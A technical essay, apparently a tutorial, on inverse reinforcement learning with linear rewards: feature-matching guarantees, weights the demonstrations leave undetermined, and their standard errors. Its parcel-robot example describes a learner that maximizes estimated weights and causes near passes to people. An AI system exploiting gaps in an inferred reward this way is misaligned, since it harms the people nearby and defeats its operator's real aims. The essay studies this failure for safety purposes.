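# Optimizing an inferred linear reward harder than the demonstrator did

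## Linear rewards and why matching the demonstrator is safe

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring what an agent is trying to achieve from how it behaves. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes down a reward, a number that scores each situation, and a program searches for behavior that collects as much of it as possible. In the inverse problem, a *learner* watches a *demonstrator*, which may be a person or another system, and looks for a reward that would explain the demonstrator's behavior. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) posed the problem this way and described the set of all rewards under which a given behavior is optimal.

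The learner then usually optimizes the reward it has inferred. It may plan further ahead than the demonstrator, react faster or have more options, and so achieve a higher inferred reward than the demonstrator ever did. Whether the demonstrator would welcome the result can depend on parts of the reward that the demonstrations never tested. This problem is simplest to study when the reward is a weighted sum of measurable features, because a theorem from 2004 establishes when the learner is safe in that case.

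### Driving as a weighted sum

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used highway driving as their example. A driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from the curb and a mild preference for some lane, among other things. Abbeel and Ng could drive, but they were not confident they could write down the exact trade-offs, and showing someone how to drive is easier than specifying them.

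In their simulator, the car travels at 25 meters per second, faster than all the other traffic. It can steer into any of three lanes or drive on the verge on either side. Since it cannot slow down, it sometimes has to leave the road to avoid a crash.

The *environment* consists of the possible states (here, where the car is and where the others are), the available actions, and the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state. A *policy*, written π, is a rule that assigns probabilities to the actions in every state. *Discounting* multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where γ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward one hundred steps away keeps about 37 percent of its weight.

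*Features* are the measurements used to compute the reward. Each state s has a list φ(s) of k features, each a number between 0 and 1. The simulator had fifteen features. Five marked the lane or verge the car was on, and ten encoded the distance to the nearest car in its lane, where a distance of zero meant a collision. A linear reward multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, so R(s) = w·φ(s). The *true weights* w* represent what the demonstrator wants, and the learner infers the *estimated weights* ŵ.

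The value of a policy is the discounted reward it collects on average, and linearity lets the weights come out of the sum:

E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ)] = E[Σ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ)] = w·E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ)] = w·μ(π)

The vector μ(π) holds the policy's *feature expectations*, the expected discounted total of each feature. A policy affects its value only through these k numbers. Two drivers who make different moves but spend the same discounted time in each lane and at each distance from other cars therefore have equal value under any choice of weights.

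Policies can also be mixed. Suppose a driver flips a coin once before setting out, then follows policy A or policy B for the whole trip. The feature expectations of this mixture lie on the straight line between those of A and B. The *attainable set*, meaning all the feature expectations a given agent can produce in a given environment, is therefore convex, with no dents or holes. *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (2019) shows that any such mixture can be converted into a single randomized policy of the same value, so the initial coin flip isn't needed.

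### The guarantee

Write μ_E for the demonstrator's feature expectations. The *displacement* is d = μ(π) − μ_E, the learner's feature expectations minus the demonstrator's. Suppose the learner has found a policy whose displacement has length at most ε, and take any weight vector w of length at most 1. Then

|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| = |w·d| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖d‖ ≤ 1·ε = ε

The equality applies the linear formula for value twice. The first inequality is the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, which holds because the dot product of two vectors is the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them, and a cosine never exceeds 1. The last step substitutes the two bounds on length. Abbeel and Ng assume that the absolute values of the true weights sum to at most 1, which keeps the reward in any state between −1 and 1 and the length of w* at or below 1. The inequality therefore applies to w*, so the learner's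 true value lies within ε of the demonstrator's.

This argument does not use the estimated weights. The bound holds for all admissible weight vectors at once, so the learner does not have to know which one is the true one. Abbeel and Ng did not rely on recovering the true weights. Arora and Doshi (2018) caution in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that performance depends on matching feature expectations, and that the match may not yield an accurate reward.

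Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call matching both necessary and sufficient for equal performance under a linear reward. Matching is necessary because, if the displacement d is not zero, the true weights w could be the vector of length 1 that points opposite to d. The learner would then fall short of the demonstrator by the length of d. This is also the most a learner can lose when it knows only the size of the true weights.

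The demonstrator does not have to be good at the task. Abbeel and Ng assume only that the demonstrator is trying to maximize some linear reward, and a learner that matches a clumsy driver will get similarly poor results. The bound limits both the learner's gain and its loss relative to the demonstrator to ε. In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, a post on Arbital from his blog on AI control, Paul Christiano writes that the method imitates the expert, never outperforms them, and reproduces every quirk of the demonstration that a linear function of the features can capture.

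Matching in this sense still requires much less than copying. The learner has to reproduce k totals but can reach them through different actions, which matters on a highway where the traffic is different every time. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) describes an extreme case in which a learner can maximize the reward without seeing any demonstrations, although no number of samples would let it reproduce the demonstrator's distribution of behavior.

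### How the learner finds a match

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm alternates between guessing weights and optimizing against the guess.

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weight vector, of length at most 1, under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin t.
3. If t is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise compute the best policy for those weights, add it to the list, and return to step 2.

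The margin t is the distance from μ_E to the nearest mixture of the policies on the list. Each round adds a policy that lies further in the demonstrator's direction, so the distance shrinks. Abbeel and Ng prove that it falls below ε within O(k/((1−γ)²ε²) · log(k/((1−γ)ε))) rounds. The learner then mixes the listed policies in the proportions that come closest to μ_E, and the inequality above applies to the mixture.

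The same picture explains why there is no particular reason to think the weights are the true ones. In a simpler variant of the algorithm, the weight vector in each round is μ_E minus the best match so far, so it points along the remaining mismatch. Christiano prefers to call it a classifier, a rule for telling the demonstrator apart from the learner's attempts, and that seems the better name for what step 2 produces.

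For the driving test, one of the two researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, some deliberately terrible. In the "nice" style, the driver put avoiding collisions first and preferred the right lane. The table gives Abbeel and Ng's figures for six of the fifteen features, scaled to approximate shares of driving time.

| Feature | Demonstrator | Learner | Estimated weight |
|---|---|---|---|
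| Collision | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | −0.0767 |
| Off-road left | 0.0000 | 0.0004 | −0.0439 |
| Left lane | 0.1325 | 0.0904 | 0.0077 |
| Middle lane | 0.2033 | 0.2287 | 0.0078 |
| Right lane | 0.5983 | 0.6041 | 0.0318 |
| Off-road right | 0.0658 | 0.0764 | −0.0035 |

The displacement over these six features has a length of about 0.05, so any reward built from them alone, with a weight vector of length at most 1, gives the two drivers scores within about 0.05 of each other on the table's scale. The match is looser for the "nasty" style, in which the driver tried to hit as many cars as possible, where the same calculation gives about 0.19.

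### What the guarantee rests on

The learner estimates μ_E by averaging over recorded trips. Abbeel and Ng show that 2k/(ε(1−γ))² · log(2k/δ) trips are enough for the guarantee to hold with probability 1 − δ. For fifteen features, a gap of 5 percent of the largest possible value and 95 percent confidence, that comes to roughly 77,000 trips. The formula covers the worst case, and far fewer trips have been enough in practice. The driving experiment used only one, but the success of its simulated drivers is experimental evidence and does not follow from the theorem. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) gives a similar bound: for every reward in the assumed class, the gap is at most twice the error in estimating the demonstrator's averages, plus a term for any bonus the method gives for random behavior. The estimation error shrinks in proportion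 to one over the square root of the number of demonstrations.

The features also have to include what the demonstrator cares about. If the true reward has a part that no weighting of the features can express, the learner may do worse than the demonstrator by an amount proportional to the largest size of that part.

The units of the features are a less obvious problem. Neu and Szepesvári (2012), in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, argue that the guarantee holds only if the learner scales the features as the demonstrator's reward does. Their example has two features with equal weights. The demonstrator scores zero on the first and some positive amount m on the second, while the learner matches the second and falls short by ε on the first. If the features are rescaled by factors λ₁ and λ₂, the learner's value divided by the demonstrator's becomes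 1 − (λ₁/λ₂)·ε/m, which falls without limit as λ₁/λ₂ grows. The inequality still holds if the length of w is measured in the learner's units, but that length may be 1,000 instead of 1, in which case an ε of 0.01 permits a loss of 10. Anyone relying on the guarantee therefore has to know at least roughly how large the largest weight could be.

Finally, the learner must be able to match the demonstrator, which means μ_E must lie in the learner's attainable set. Christiano gives the example of a video game in which the human player sometimes collects a star and the learner cannot learn to do so. Collecting stars then perfectly distinguishes the human from the learner, so the algorithm puts its weight on that feature. A learner trained on those weights tries to collect stars and may finish with very few points, even if it could have scored as well as the human.

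### Matching and maximizing

We can use the output of inverse reinforcement learning in two ways. *Matching* means reproducing the demonstrator's feature expectations, while *maximizing* means searching for the policy with the highest ŵ·μ(π), where ŵ is the vector of estimated weights. The guarantee applies only to matching.

Matching the demonstrator is easy to confuse with maximizing a guessed reward because the algorithm maximizes in every round. Each policy that step 4 adds to the list is the best policy for some guessed weights, and only the final mixing makes the result safe. Abbeel and Ng also allow a shortcut, in which the designer looks through the list and picks a policy that seems acceptable. They prove a weaker guarantee for this shortcut, which is that whatever the true weights are, at least one policy on the list comes within ε of the demonstrator or beats it. Which one depends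 on the true weights, so a person has to choose. They picked their simulated drivers this way, so each driver maximizes some guessed reward, and each came close to its demonstrator. The "nasty" driver overshot slightly, spending 13.3 percent of its time in collisions compared with the demonstrator's 11.7 percent. They also write that "our theory makes no guarantee about any set of weights w found".

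Matching the demonstrator is often not enough, because people usually want a reward in order to go beyond the demonstrations. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, give the example of a robot that has to cross a city quickly. A robot that copies the expert's turns won't know what to do at the first intersection the expert never visited, but one that has learned to favor high speed limits and few stop signs can plan its own route. They add that the best policy for the expert may not be best for a robot with a different body or different capabilities. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour similarly distinguish imitation in the same environment, where the behavior induced by the reward matters, from transfer to a new environment, where recovering the reward itself matters.

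Matching brings the learner to μ_E, wherever that lies in the attainable set. Maximizing a linear function over a convex set leads to its edge, usually to a corner. A more skilled learner has a larger attainable set, so the corner is farther away. The length of the displacement from μ_E then depends on the learner's abilities and is no longer bounded by a small ε. Cauchy-Schwarz still holds, but it only bounds the loss by this length, which is now very large.

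In the driving data, for example, the demonstrator never drove on the left-hand verge in any of the five styles. For the nice style, the algorithm's weights penalize a moment on that verge more than half as heavily as a moment of collision. For "right lane nice", which also avoids collisions, they penalize it only about a twentieth as heavily as a collision. While the learner matches the demonstrator, it stays off the left verge, so neither penalty affects true value. If a car instead maximizes the reward given by these weights, in traffic where the left verge offers a way through, the size of the penalty helps determine whether the car drives there.

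An *undetermined direction* is one in which the weights can change with little or no loss of fit to the demonstrations. The *consistent weights* are all the weight vectors that explain the demonstrations about as well as ŵ does. At zero displacement, it makes no difference which of them is true. What happens to the demonstrator's true reward when the learner moves away from the demonstrator's feature expectations and its behavior starts to depend on weights that the demonstrations didn't determine?

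## Finding which weights the demonstrations leave undetermined

The answer depends first on which weights the demonstrations left undetermined. A small example shows how to calculate this.

An operator steers a parcel robot around a warehouse by remote control. The learner records three features of each shift: parcels delivered, units of energy used, and near passes to people. The operator's true weights are w* = (1, −2, −5), so using one unit of energy cancels out the value of delivering two parcels, and one near pass cancels out five. The operator can drive in three ways, all through aisles where nobody walks, and picks the one labeled B.

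| Option | Parcels | Energy | Near passes | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| B | 46 | 12 | 0 | 22 |
| C | 48 | 14 | 0 | 20 |

### Each choice is an inequality

An operator who always picks the best option must value B at least as highly as A. B delivers six more parcels than A and uses two more units of energy, so for unknown weights w = (w₁, w₂, w₃)

6w₁ + 2w₂ ≥ 0

Comparing B with C in the same way gives

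−2w₁ − 2w₂ ≥ 0

Adding the two inequalities gives 4w₁ ≥ 0, so the operator doesn't dislike delivering parcels. The scale of the weights is still undetermined. Neu and Szepesvári point out that multiplying a reward by any positive number leaves the best behavior unchanged, and that a reward of zero everywhere is always a solution. Setting w₁ = 1 removes both problems and expresses the other weights in parcels. The inequalities then reduce to −3 ≤ w₂ ≤ −1.

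The near-pass weight w₃ doesn't affect the comparison, because none of the three options has a near pass. The weights (1, −2, −5), (1, −2, 0) and (1, −2, 40) explain the choice of B equally well, although the last describes an operator who likes near passes. The consistent weights therefore form a strip that is two units wide in the energy direction and unlimited in the near-pass direction. In the terms of the previous section, (0, 0, 1) is an undetermined direction.

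Most software returns a single point from this strip. A common method finds the best fit with a small penalty on large weights. Under weights (1, w₂, w₃), B beats A by 6 + 2w₂ and beats C by −2 − 2w₂. The best fit makes the smaller of these margins as large as possible, which happens at w₂ = −2, where both equal 2. The near-pass weight doesn't affect either margin, so even a tiny penalty sets it to zero, and the fit is ŵ = (1, −2, 0). A penalty heavy enough to override the margins would move the energy weight to −1, the consistent value closest to zero. The first two fitted weights are exactly right, but the third is wrong by five parcels per near pass. Its zero comes from the penalty, but in the output it looks the same as a zero that the demonstrations support.

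Longer tasks involve many choices in a row, and the same reasoning applies to each. Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build on Ng and Russell's description of the rewards that make a policy optimal. Let μ(s,a) be the feature expectations from taking action a in state s and following the demonstrator's policy afterwards. If the demonstrator took a in s, then for every alternative action b

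w·(μ(s,a) − μ(s,b)) ≥ 0

Each inequality restricts the weight vectors to one side of a plane through the origin, and the consistent weights are those that satisfy every inequality.

How much a demonstration narrows the weights depends on where it goes. Brown and Niekum use a grid of six cells, some white and some grey, with one weight for each color. A demonstration from one starting cell shows that neither color has a positive weight and that grey is no better than white, but the two could still be equally bad. In a demonstration from the top right corner, the demonstrator goes around the grey even though the shorter path leads through it. This demonstration narrows the weights as much as the complete policy would.

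The learner could have learned about w₃ without the operator making a near pass. Suppose the operator had turned down a fourth option that offered 50 parcels for 12 units of energy and two near passes. Then −4w₁ − 2w₃ ≥ 0, and with w₁ = 1 the near-pass weight is at most −2. A learner therefore needs a record of the demonstrator's available options as well as its choices. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of how researchers infer travelers' preferences from their routes, makes the general point that choices are evidence about payoffs only relative to the available options, how the environment works and what the traveler knew.

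It is safer to look at directions in weight space one at a time than to measure the volume of weights that remain, because the volume can shrink greatly while some directions stay undetermined. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines ambiguity as the volume of consistent weights among vectors of length at most 1. By this measure the choice of B is very informative, since it eliminates about 93 percent of the volume, yet it does not constrain the near-pass weight. Brown and Niekum describe a worse case, in which a demonstrator takes two equally good actions in the same state. Two opposite inequalities then hold at once and become an equation, so the volume falls to zero while every direction but one may still be undetermined.

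More feedback of the same kind won't necessarily help either. Larian and colleagues show that even unlimited feedback in a single environment leaves some ambiguity about the reward. For example, the operator could drive B a thousand times without narrowing the range of possible values for w₃.

### When the demonstrator makes mistakes

Real operators don't always pick the best option, and the inequalities handle mistakes badly. If the operator picks A once, B many times and C once, and the learner treats each choice as optimal, then A, B and C must have equal value. This forces w₁ = w₂ = 0, so the learner would infer that the operator cares about nothing except, possibly, near passes.

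The usual remedy is to model the demonstrator as choosing better options more often. The probability of an option is proportional to exp(w·μ/T), where the temperature T sets how random the choices are. At T = 1, the operator picks B 79 percent of the time, and A and C about 11 percent each. At T = 0.5, the operator picks B 96 percent of the time. As T approaches zero, the model reduces to inequalities again. Larian and colleagues note that this holds for demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops.

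Some randomness makes the demonstrator more informative. The logarithms of the odds between options are

ln(P_B/P_A) = (6w₁ + 2w₂)/T

ln(P_B/P_C) = (−2w₁ − 2w₂)/T

Over many shifts both come out near 2, and solving the two equations gives w₁/T = 1 and w₂/T = −2. The learner now has an estimate of the energy weight, where before it had only an interval. But it learns only the ratio of each weight to the temperature. An operator with twice the weights and twice the temperature would behave identically, an ambiguity that *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* also describes. Fixing w₁ = 1 again removes the ambiguity, and the frequencies then determine T.

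The near-pass weight is missing from both equations, as it was from both inequalities, so no method can recover it from these choices. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that if two rewards produce the same distribution of behavior, the data have the same distribution under either, so no estimator that uses only those data can tell them apart.

### Curvature and standard error

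In practice many weights are neither fully determined nor fully open. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour work out how precisely a learner can estimate each one. They assume a linear reward and look for weights under which a *soft-optimal* policy resembles the demonstrator. A soft-optimal policy maximizes reward plus T times its entropy, a measure of how random its actions are, and this produces the kind of noisy choice described above. (They write β for the temperature.)

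The learner minimizes the loss

L(w) = J*(w) − w·μ_E

where J*(w) is the highest attainable total of reward and entropy bonus, and μ_E is the demonstrator's feature expectations. For a single choice among the operator's options,

J*(w) = T · ln(exp(w·μ_A/T) + exp(w·μ_B/T) + exp(w·μ_C/T))

The gradient of the loss is μ(π_w) − μ_E, where π_w is the soft-optimal policy for w. The gradient is zero at the minimum, so the learner's expected features match the demonstrator's there.

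How sharply the loss rises on either side of the minimum depends on its *curvature*. The Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives, contains the curvature in every direction, and here it measures how fast the policy's feature expectations shift as the weights change. Along a direction v, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's formula is

vᵀHv = (1/T) · Σₜ E[Aₜ(v)²]

where Aₜ(v) is the amount by which the action at step t raises or lowers the expected total of the feature combination v, compared with the policy's average in that state. A sum of squares is zero only if every term is zero. The curvature along v therefore vanishes only when none of the available actions makes any difference to the expected total of v.

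Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the directions of zero curvature are exactly those in which the weights can change without changing any soft-optimal behavior, and that these directions are the same for all weights. Which weights are completely undetermined therefore depends on the environment and the features, not on what the demonstrator wants, so an analyst can find these directions before seeing any demonstrations.

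In Abbeel and Ng's highway simulator, exactly one of the five lane and verge features equals 1 at any moment. Adding the same amount to all five weights therefore changes the value of every policy equally. No driver would behave differently, so the demonstrations leave this amount undetermined. This is harmless if every drive has the same length. If a learner could end the drive early, the added amount would become a reward or a penalty for continuing to drive.

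For directions with some curvature, the same paper bounds the squared weight error times the curvature, so the error can be large in a flat direction even when the fit is good. The bound shrinks as 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that no method can achieve a faster rate when the environment is deterministic and the demonstrator is soft-optimal for some linear reward.

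Under those two conditions, we can get a simple standard error from their results.

1. In large samples, the covariance matrix of the estimated weights is approximately H⁻¹ΣH⁻¹/n. Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the demonstrator's feature totals, which records how much each feature varies from one demonstration to the next and which features vary together.
2. If the demonstrator is soft-optimal and only the demonstrator's own choices are random, then Σ = T·H.
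3. Substituting H = Σ/T gives T²Σ⁻¹/n.
4. A principal direction of Σ is one along which the features vary independently of the other principal directions. If the demonstrator's standard deviation along it is σ, the variance of the estimated weight is T²/(nσ²).

The standard error is the square root:

standard error = T/(σ√n)

The squared error of T²/(nσ²) along a principal direction agrees with Appendix D of the paper, which gives a total curvature-weighted squared error of Tk/n for k features. The curvature along that direction is σ²/T, so the direction contributes T/n to the total, and all k directions together contribute Tk/n.

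For the operator at T = 1, with 100 recorded choices, the formula gives these results:

| Direction (parcels, energy, near passes) | Spread σ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| (0.92, 0.40, 0) | 2.19 | 0.05 |
| (0.40, −0.92, 0) | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0 | no limit |

The middle row is a combination of weights. The options with more parcels also use more energy, so an operator who cares more about both delivering parcels and saving energy makes much the same choices. With the parcel weight fixed at 1, the standard error of the energy weight is about 0.11, which is much more precise than the interval from −3 to −1.

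The formula also covers features that vary only a little. With T = 1 and n = 100, a spread of 1 gives a standard error of 0.1, while a spread of 0.01 gives 10. If the feature is a near pass that happens once in 10,000 shifts, its spread is 0.01, and there is about a 99 percent chance that 100 recorded shifts contain none. A standard error of 10 should be read as "unknown". The number of demonstrations required to guarantee the approximation rises as the curvature falls, and 100 would be far too few here. Reducing the error to 0.1 would take a million demonstrations.

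The condition in step 2 is easy to violate. Suppose the number of people in the aisles changes from shift to shift, so that near passes vary with a spread of 1, but the operator's steering accounts for a spread of only 0.01. Using the overall spread in the formula would give an error of 0.1, although the operator's choices can't support an error below about 10. The σ in the formula must come from the demonstrator's own choices. Variation in the starting situation counts as environmental noise, so σ has to be measured across demonstrations that began in the same situation.

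### Features that never vary and features nobody watched

The standard error exposes a feature that never varied. It does not expose one that varied while the demonstrator paid no attention to it.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe a person teaching a robot to carry a cup of coffee across a cluttered table. The person keeps the cup upright and avoids collisions, but passes a laptop at varying distances. Staying away from the laptop matters to this person too, but it is hard to control everything at once. Merker and colleagues model this by giving each feature its own level of attention aᵢ, so that the probability of a demonstration is proportional to

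exp(a₁w₁φ₁ + a₂w₂φ₂ + …)

where φᵢ is the demonstration's total of feature i. Attention and weight enter only as a product. A weight of −5 with half the usual attention looks exactly like a weight of −2.5 with full attention, and with no attention at all, every weight fits equally well.

Suppose the operator drives through busy aisles while watching the battery gauge and ignoring the people. Near passes now vary with a spread of 1 because of how the operator steers. After 100 demonstrations, a learner that assumes the operator pays full attention estimates the near-pass weight as 0, with a standard error of 0.1. The true weight is −5, fifty standard errors away. The learner has correctly estimated the product of attention and weight, which is zero because the operator ignores people, so more demonstrations would shrink the standard error without moving the estimate toward −5.

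Merker and colleagues represent both problems with an attention level close to zero, because the demonstrations can't determine the weight in either case. But the two look quite different in the recorded data. A feature that never varied has no spread and an infinite standard error, while an ignored feature may have a large spread and a small standard error. They use such variation to detect inattention.

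A feature that stays constant may be the most important of all, because people take care to control what matters to them. Suppose the operator repeatedly chooses between two routes that are identical except that one has a near pass. At T = 1, the results depend on the true weight as follows:

| True near-pass weight | Share of choices with a near pass | Spread σ | Standard error after 100 choices |
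|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| −5 | 0.67% | 0.082 | 1.2 |
| −10 | 0.005% | 0.007 | 15 |

The larger the operator's penalty for near passes, the less precisely the learner can estimate it. Once the penalty is large, increasing it by one parcel multiplies the standard error by roughly 1.6.

In this case the operator could have made near passes but didn't, which gives the learner some information about the weight. If 100 choices contain no near passes, the learner can conclude with 95 percent confidence that the weight is about −3.5 or lower. Options A, B and C never offered a near pass, so the learner can't draw that conclusion from them. The recorded features contain no near passes in either case, so a learner that ignores the rejected options can't tell a strong aversion from a lack of opportunity.

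A demonstrator may have no opportunity to show an aversion because someone has already acted on it. A warehouse manager who worries about injuries, for example, may keep people out of the robot's aisles altogether. The number of near passes is then always zero, and the operator never has to make a decision about them. The floor plan reflects the manager's concern, but inverse reinforcement learning infers weights only from the demonstrations. I would therefore treat a constant safety feature as a warning that the feature may matter, and certainly not as grounds for giving it a weight of zero.

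### Checking a set of demonstrations

In practice the check has four steps.

1. **List the constraints.** For each recorded choice, write down the options the demonstrator had, including the rejected ones, and subtract their feature expectations. If the demonstrator is close to optimal, each difference is an inequality. Fix one weight to set the scale, then find the smallest and largest consistent value of each of the others. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) uses people's stated preferences in this way and keeps the whole region of consistent weights as its output. For the parcel robot, the energy weight lies between −3 and −1 and the near-pass weight has no limits.

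2. **Compute the covariance.** If the demonstrator is noisy, calculate how the feature totals vary among demonstrations that start from the same situation, and average the results over situations. Choose sensible units first. Counting energy in units a thousand times smaller makes its spread a thousand times larger, which can change the principal directions and their order. A practical choice is to scale each feature so that one unit is a change the demonstrator would care about.

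3. **Rank the directions by standard error.** Find the principal directions and calculate T/(σ√n) for each. The temperature multiplies every standard error equally, so the ranking does not depend on it. Judging whether an error is too large does require an estimate of T, along with a rough idea of how large the weight could plausibly be. An error of 0.3 is tolerable for a weight near −5 but not for one near 0.1. If the environment is random, the formula is only a guide, and the curvature has to come from a simulator or a model of the environment.

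4. **Ask what each weak direction means.** Some are harmless, like the sum of the lane features on drives of fixed length, because nothing the learner does can change them. Others are trade-offs that the demonstrator rarely faced, such as parcels against energy, and more varied choices would settle them. The dangerous ones are features that were constant for the demonstrator but that the learner, with its extra options, can change. It is also worth checking weights that came out near zero with a small standard error, since the demonstrator may not have been paying attention. This doesn't always cause harm. In a simulation by Merker and colleagues, the learner did well from the start even though the demonstrator had ignored the robot arm's height above the table. They suggest that movements that were good on the other three features happened to be good on height as well.

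## Working out what a stronger optimizer gains

An undetermined weight matters only when the learner must choose between policies that differ in the feature that weight multiplies, so the damage it can do depends on which policies the learner can reach. In two cases the learner finds nothing to exploit, and we can see from the assumptions behind those cases what changes when the learner is stronger than the demonstrator.

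### Two cases with nothing to exploit

Suppose the demonstrator was exactly optimal and had the same attainable set as the learner. A weight vector w is then consistent only if w·μ_E ≥ w·μ(π) for every policy π, so w·d ≤ 0 for every displacement d. The estimate ŵ is consistent, so no policy can beat the demonstrator's score under ŵ, however hard the learner searches. If the parcel robot can choose only among A, B and C, it picks B under any consistent weights.

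A tie can still lead the robot to choose a bad route. Suppose the operator and the robot both have a fourth route with B's 46 parcels and 12 units of energy, plus six near passes. The operator rejects it, so the near-pass weight is at most zero. If the weight is zero, the route ties with B at 22, although its true value is −8, and a program that returns any top-scoring option may return it. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) proves a related result. In some environments, an estimated reward makes the expert's policy optimal but gives equal scores to two other policies, one far worse than the other.

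The largest-margin fit from the previous section breaks this tie. It makes B beat every alternative by 2, which requires a near-pass weight of −1/3. A designer can also have the learner keep the demonstrator's policy unless another one scores strictly higher.

The learner also can't exploit an error in its weights that lies along a direction of exactly zero curvature. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that changing the weights along such a direction adds the same constant to the value of every policy, as long as the starting situations and the dynamics stay fixed. At each step, the added reward equals some quantity attached to the current state minus the expected value of that quantity in the next state. Over a whole trip these terms cancel in pairs, leaving only the quantity at the starting state, which no policy can influence. For example, a robot might gain one point on entering the loading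 bay and lose it on leaving the bay or at the end of the shift. Its total from the bay is always zero, so the number of points doesn't matter.

The near-pass direction also has zero curvature when A, B and C are the only options, and it becomes dangerous only when the robot has other options.

### What a stronger learner changes

A larger attainable set undermines both cases. The inequalities cover only the options the demonstrator could have taken, so a robot that brakes faster, plans further ahead or can enter an aisle closed to the operator has options that no inequality covers. The curvature calculation likewise uses the demonstrator's actions, and a new action may change a feature that none of the old ones could.

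Errors in the weights can cause a loss even when the learner has no new abilities. With very few recorded choices, the energy weight might be estimated at −0.9, just outside the consistent range of −3 to −1. C then scores 35.4 and B scores 35.2, so the robot switches to C and loses 2 in true value.

A new environment removes the cancellation that made zero-curvature directions safe. Suppose that in another warehouse a shift ends when the battery runs out, and the robot keeps its point if it is in the loading bay then. The point now gives the robot a reason to finish there. The operator's routes may also not be optimal in the second warehouse, even if they were in the first.

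### Splitting the promised gain

Call ŵ·d the *promised gain*, the improvement over the demonstrator that the learner's own weights predict. It has two parts:

ŵ·d = w*·d + (ŵ − w*)·d

The first part is the true gain and the second is the error. The learner sees only their sum.

Suppose the robot can order its stops better than the operator and can also use aisles where people walk. This gives it three new options, D, E and F. The estimated weights are still ŵ = (1, −2, 0), and the true weights are (1, −2, −5). Gains are measured relative to B.

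| Option | Parcels | Energy | Near passes | Estimated value | True value | Promised gain | True gain | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 46 | 12 | 0 | 22 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 50 | 12 | 0 | 26 | 26 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| E | 58 | 13 | 2 | 32 | 22 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| F | 70 | 14 | 9 | 42 | −3 | 20 | −25 | 45 |

The robot picks F, which leaves the operator 25 worse off than B. The whole error comes from the near-pass weight. Option E delivers 12 more parcels than B, but two near passes cancel that benefit.

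In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) makes a similar split for text generators trained on human preferences. He writes the learned reward as a mixture of true quality and a spurious feature that the preference data happen to reward, and shows that the spurious part can dominate the selection as optimization gets stronger. He also proves that if two weightings have different best outputs, a generator optimized hard enough for one is strictly suboptimal under the other. For the robot, F is best under the estimated weights, but D is best under the true ones, where F scores 29 less. Gans compares the outcome with the best one available, so his result doesn't establish that the operator ends up worse off than before. That requires a comparison with B, and E shows that a learner can fall well short of the best option without doing worse than the demonstrator.

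### The standard error of the gain

A designer doesn't know w*, so the error column isn't available in practice. If the demonstrator is noisy, however, the covariance of the estimated weights gives the likely size of the error. Under the previous section's conditions (a soft-optimal demonstrator and no randomness except in its choices), that covariance is T²Σ⁻¹/n. For a fixed displacement d, the variance of (ŵ − w*)·d is therefore dᵀ(T²Σ⁻¹/n)d, and its square root is

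standard error of the promised gain = (T/√n) · √(dᵀΣ⁻¹d)

The second factor is the length of the displacement, measured relative to the demonstrator's own spread. If only one feature changes, and its variation is unrelated to that of the others, the factor is the change divided by σ, the feature's usual spread, so a change of 3σ gives a standard error of 3T/√n. A displacement that looks small in ordinary units can be large on this scale if the demonstrator hardly varied the feature.

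With T = 1 and 100 recorded choices, the formula gives the following for the robot:

| Option | Promised gain | Standard error, parcels and energy only | Standard error, all features |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| E | 10 | 1.2 | no limit |
| F | 20 | 2.5 | no limit |

Most of the uncertainty in the third column is about the overall scale of the weights. Fixing the parcel weight at 1 reduces that uncertainty to zero for D, 0.11 for E and 0.22 for F. The gains for E and F are still completely unknown, because both involve near passes and the operator's spread in that feature is zero.

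If near passes had instead varied across the operator's choices with a spread of 0.1, independently of the other features, the nine near passes in F would be 90 spreads away. The standard error of F's gain would then be about 9.3. Reducing that error below 1 would take roughly 8,700 recorded choices, while D would need no more data than before.

The formula applies to a displacement d chosen without looking at the estimated weights. A learner that searches for the highest predicted gain tends to find displacements with a positive error, so the formula understates the error for the one the learner picks. Among all displacements of length r, measured in the demonstrator's spread, the largest error has a root mean square of rT√(k/n), where k is the number of features. This is √k times the standard error for a fixed displacement, or almost four times with fifteen features. Like the standard error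 of a single weight, the formula also doesn't account for inattention.

### Ignoring a harm and seeking it

With a near-pass weight of zero, the robot is indifferent to near passes. It makes nine in F because the fastest routes run through busy aisles, and it has no reason to make a tenth unless that helps with parcels or energy.

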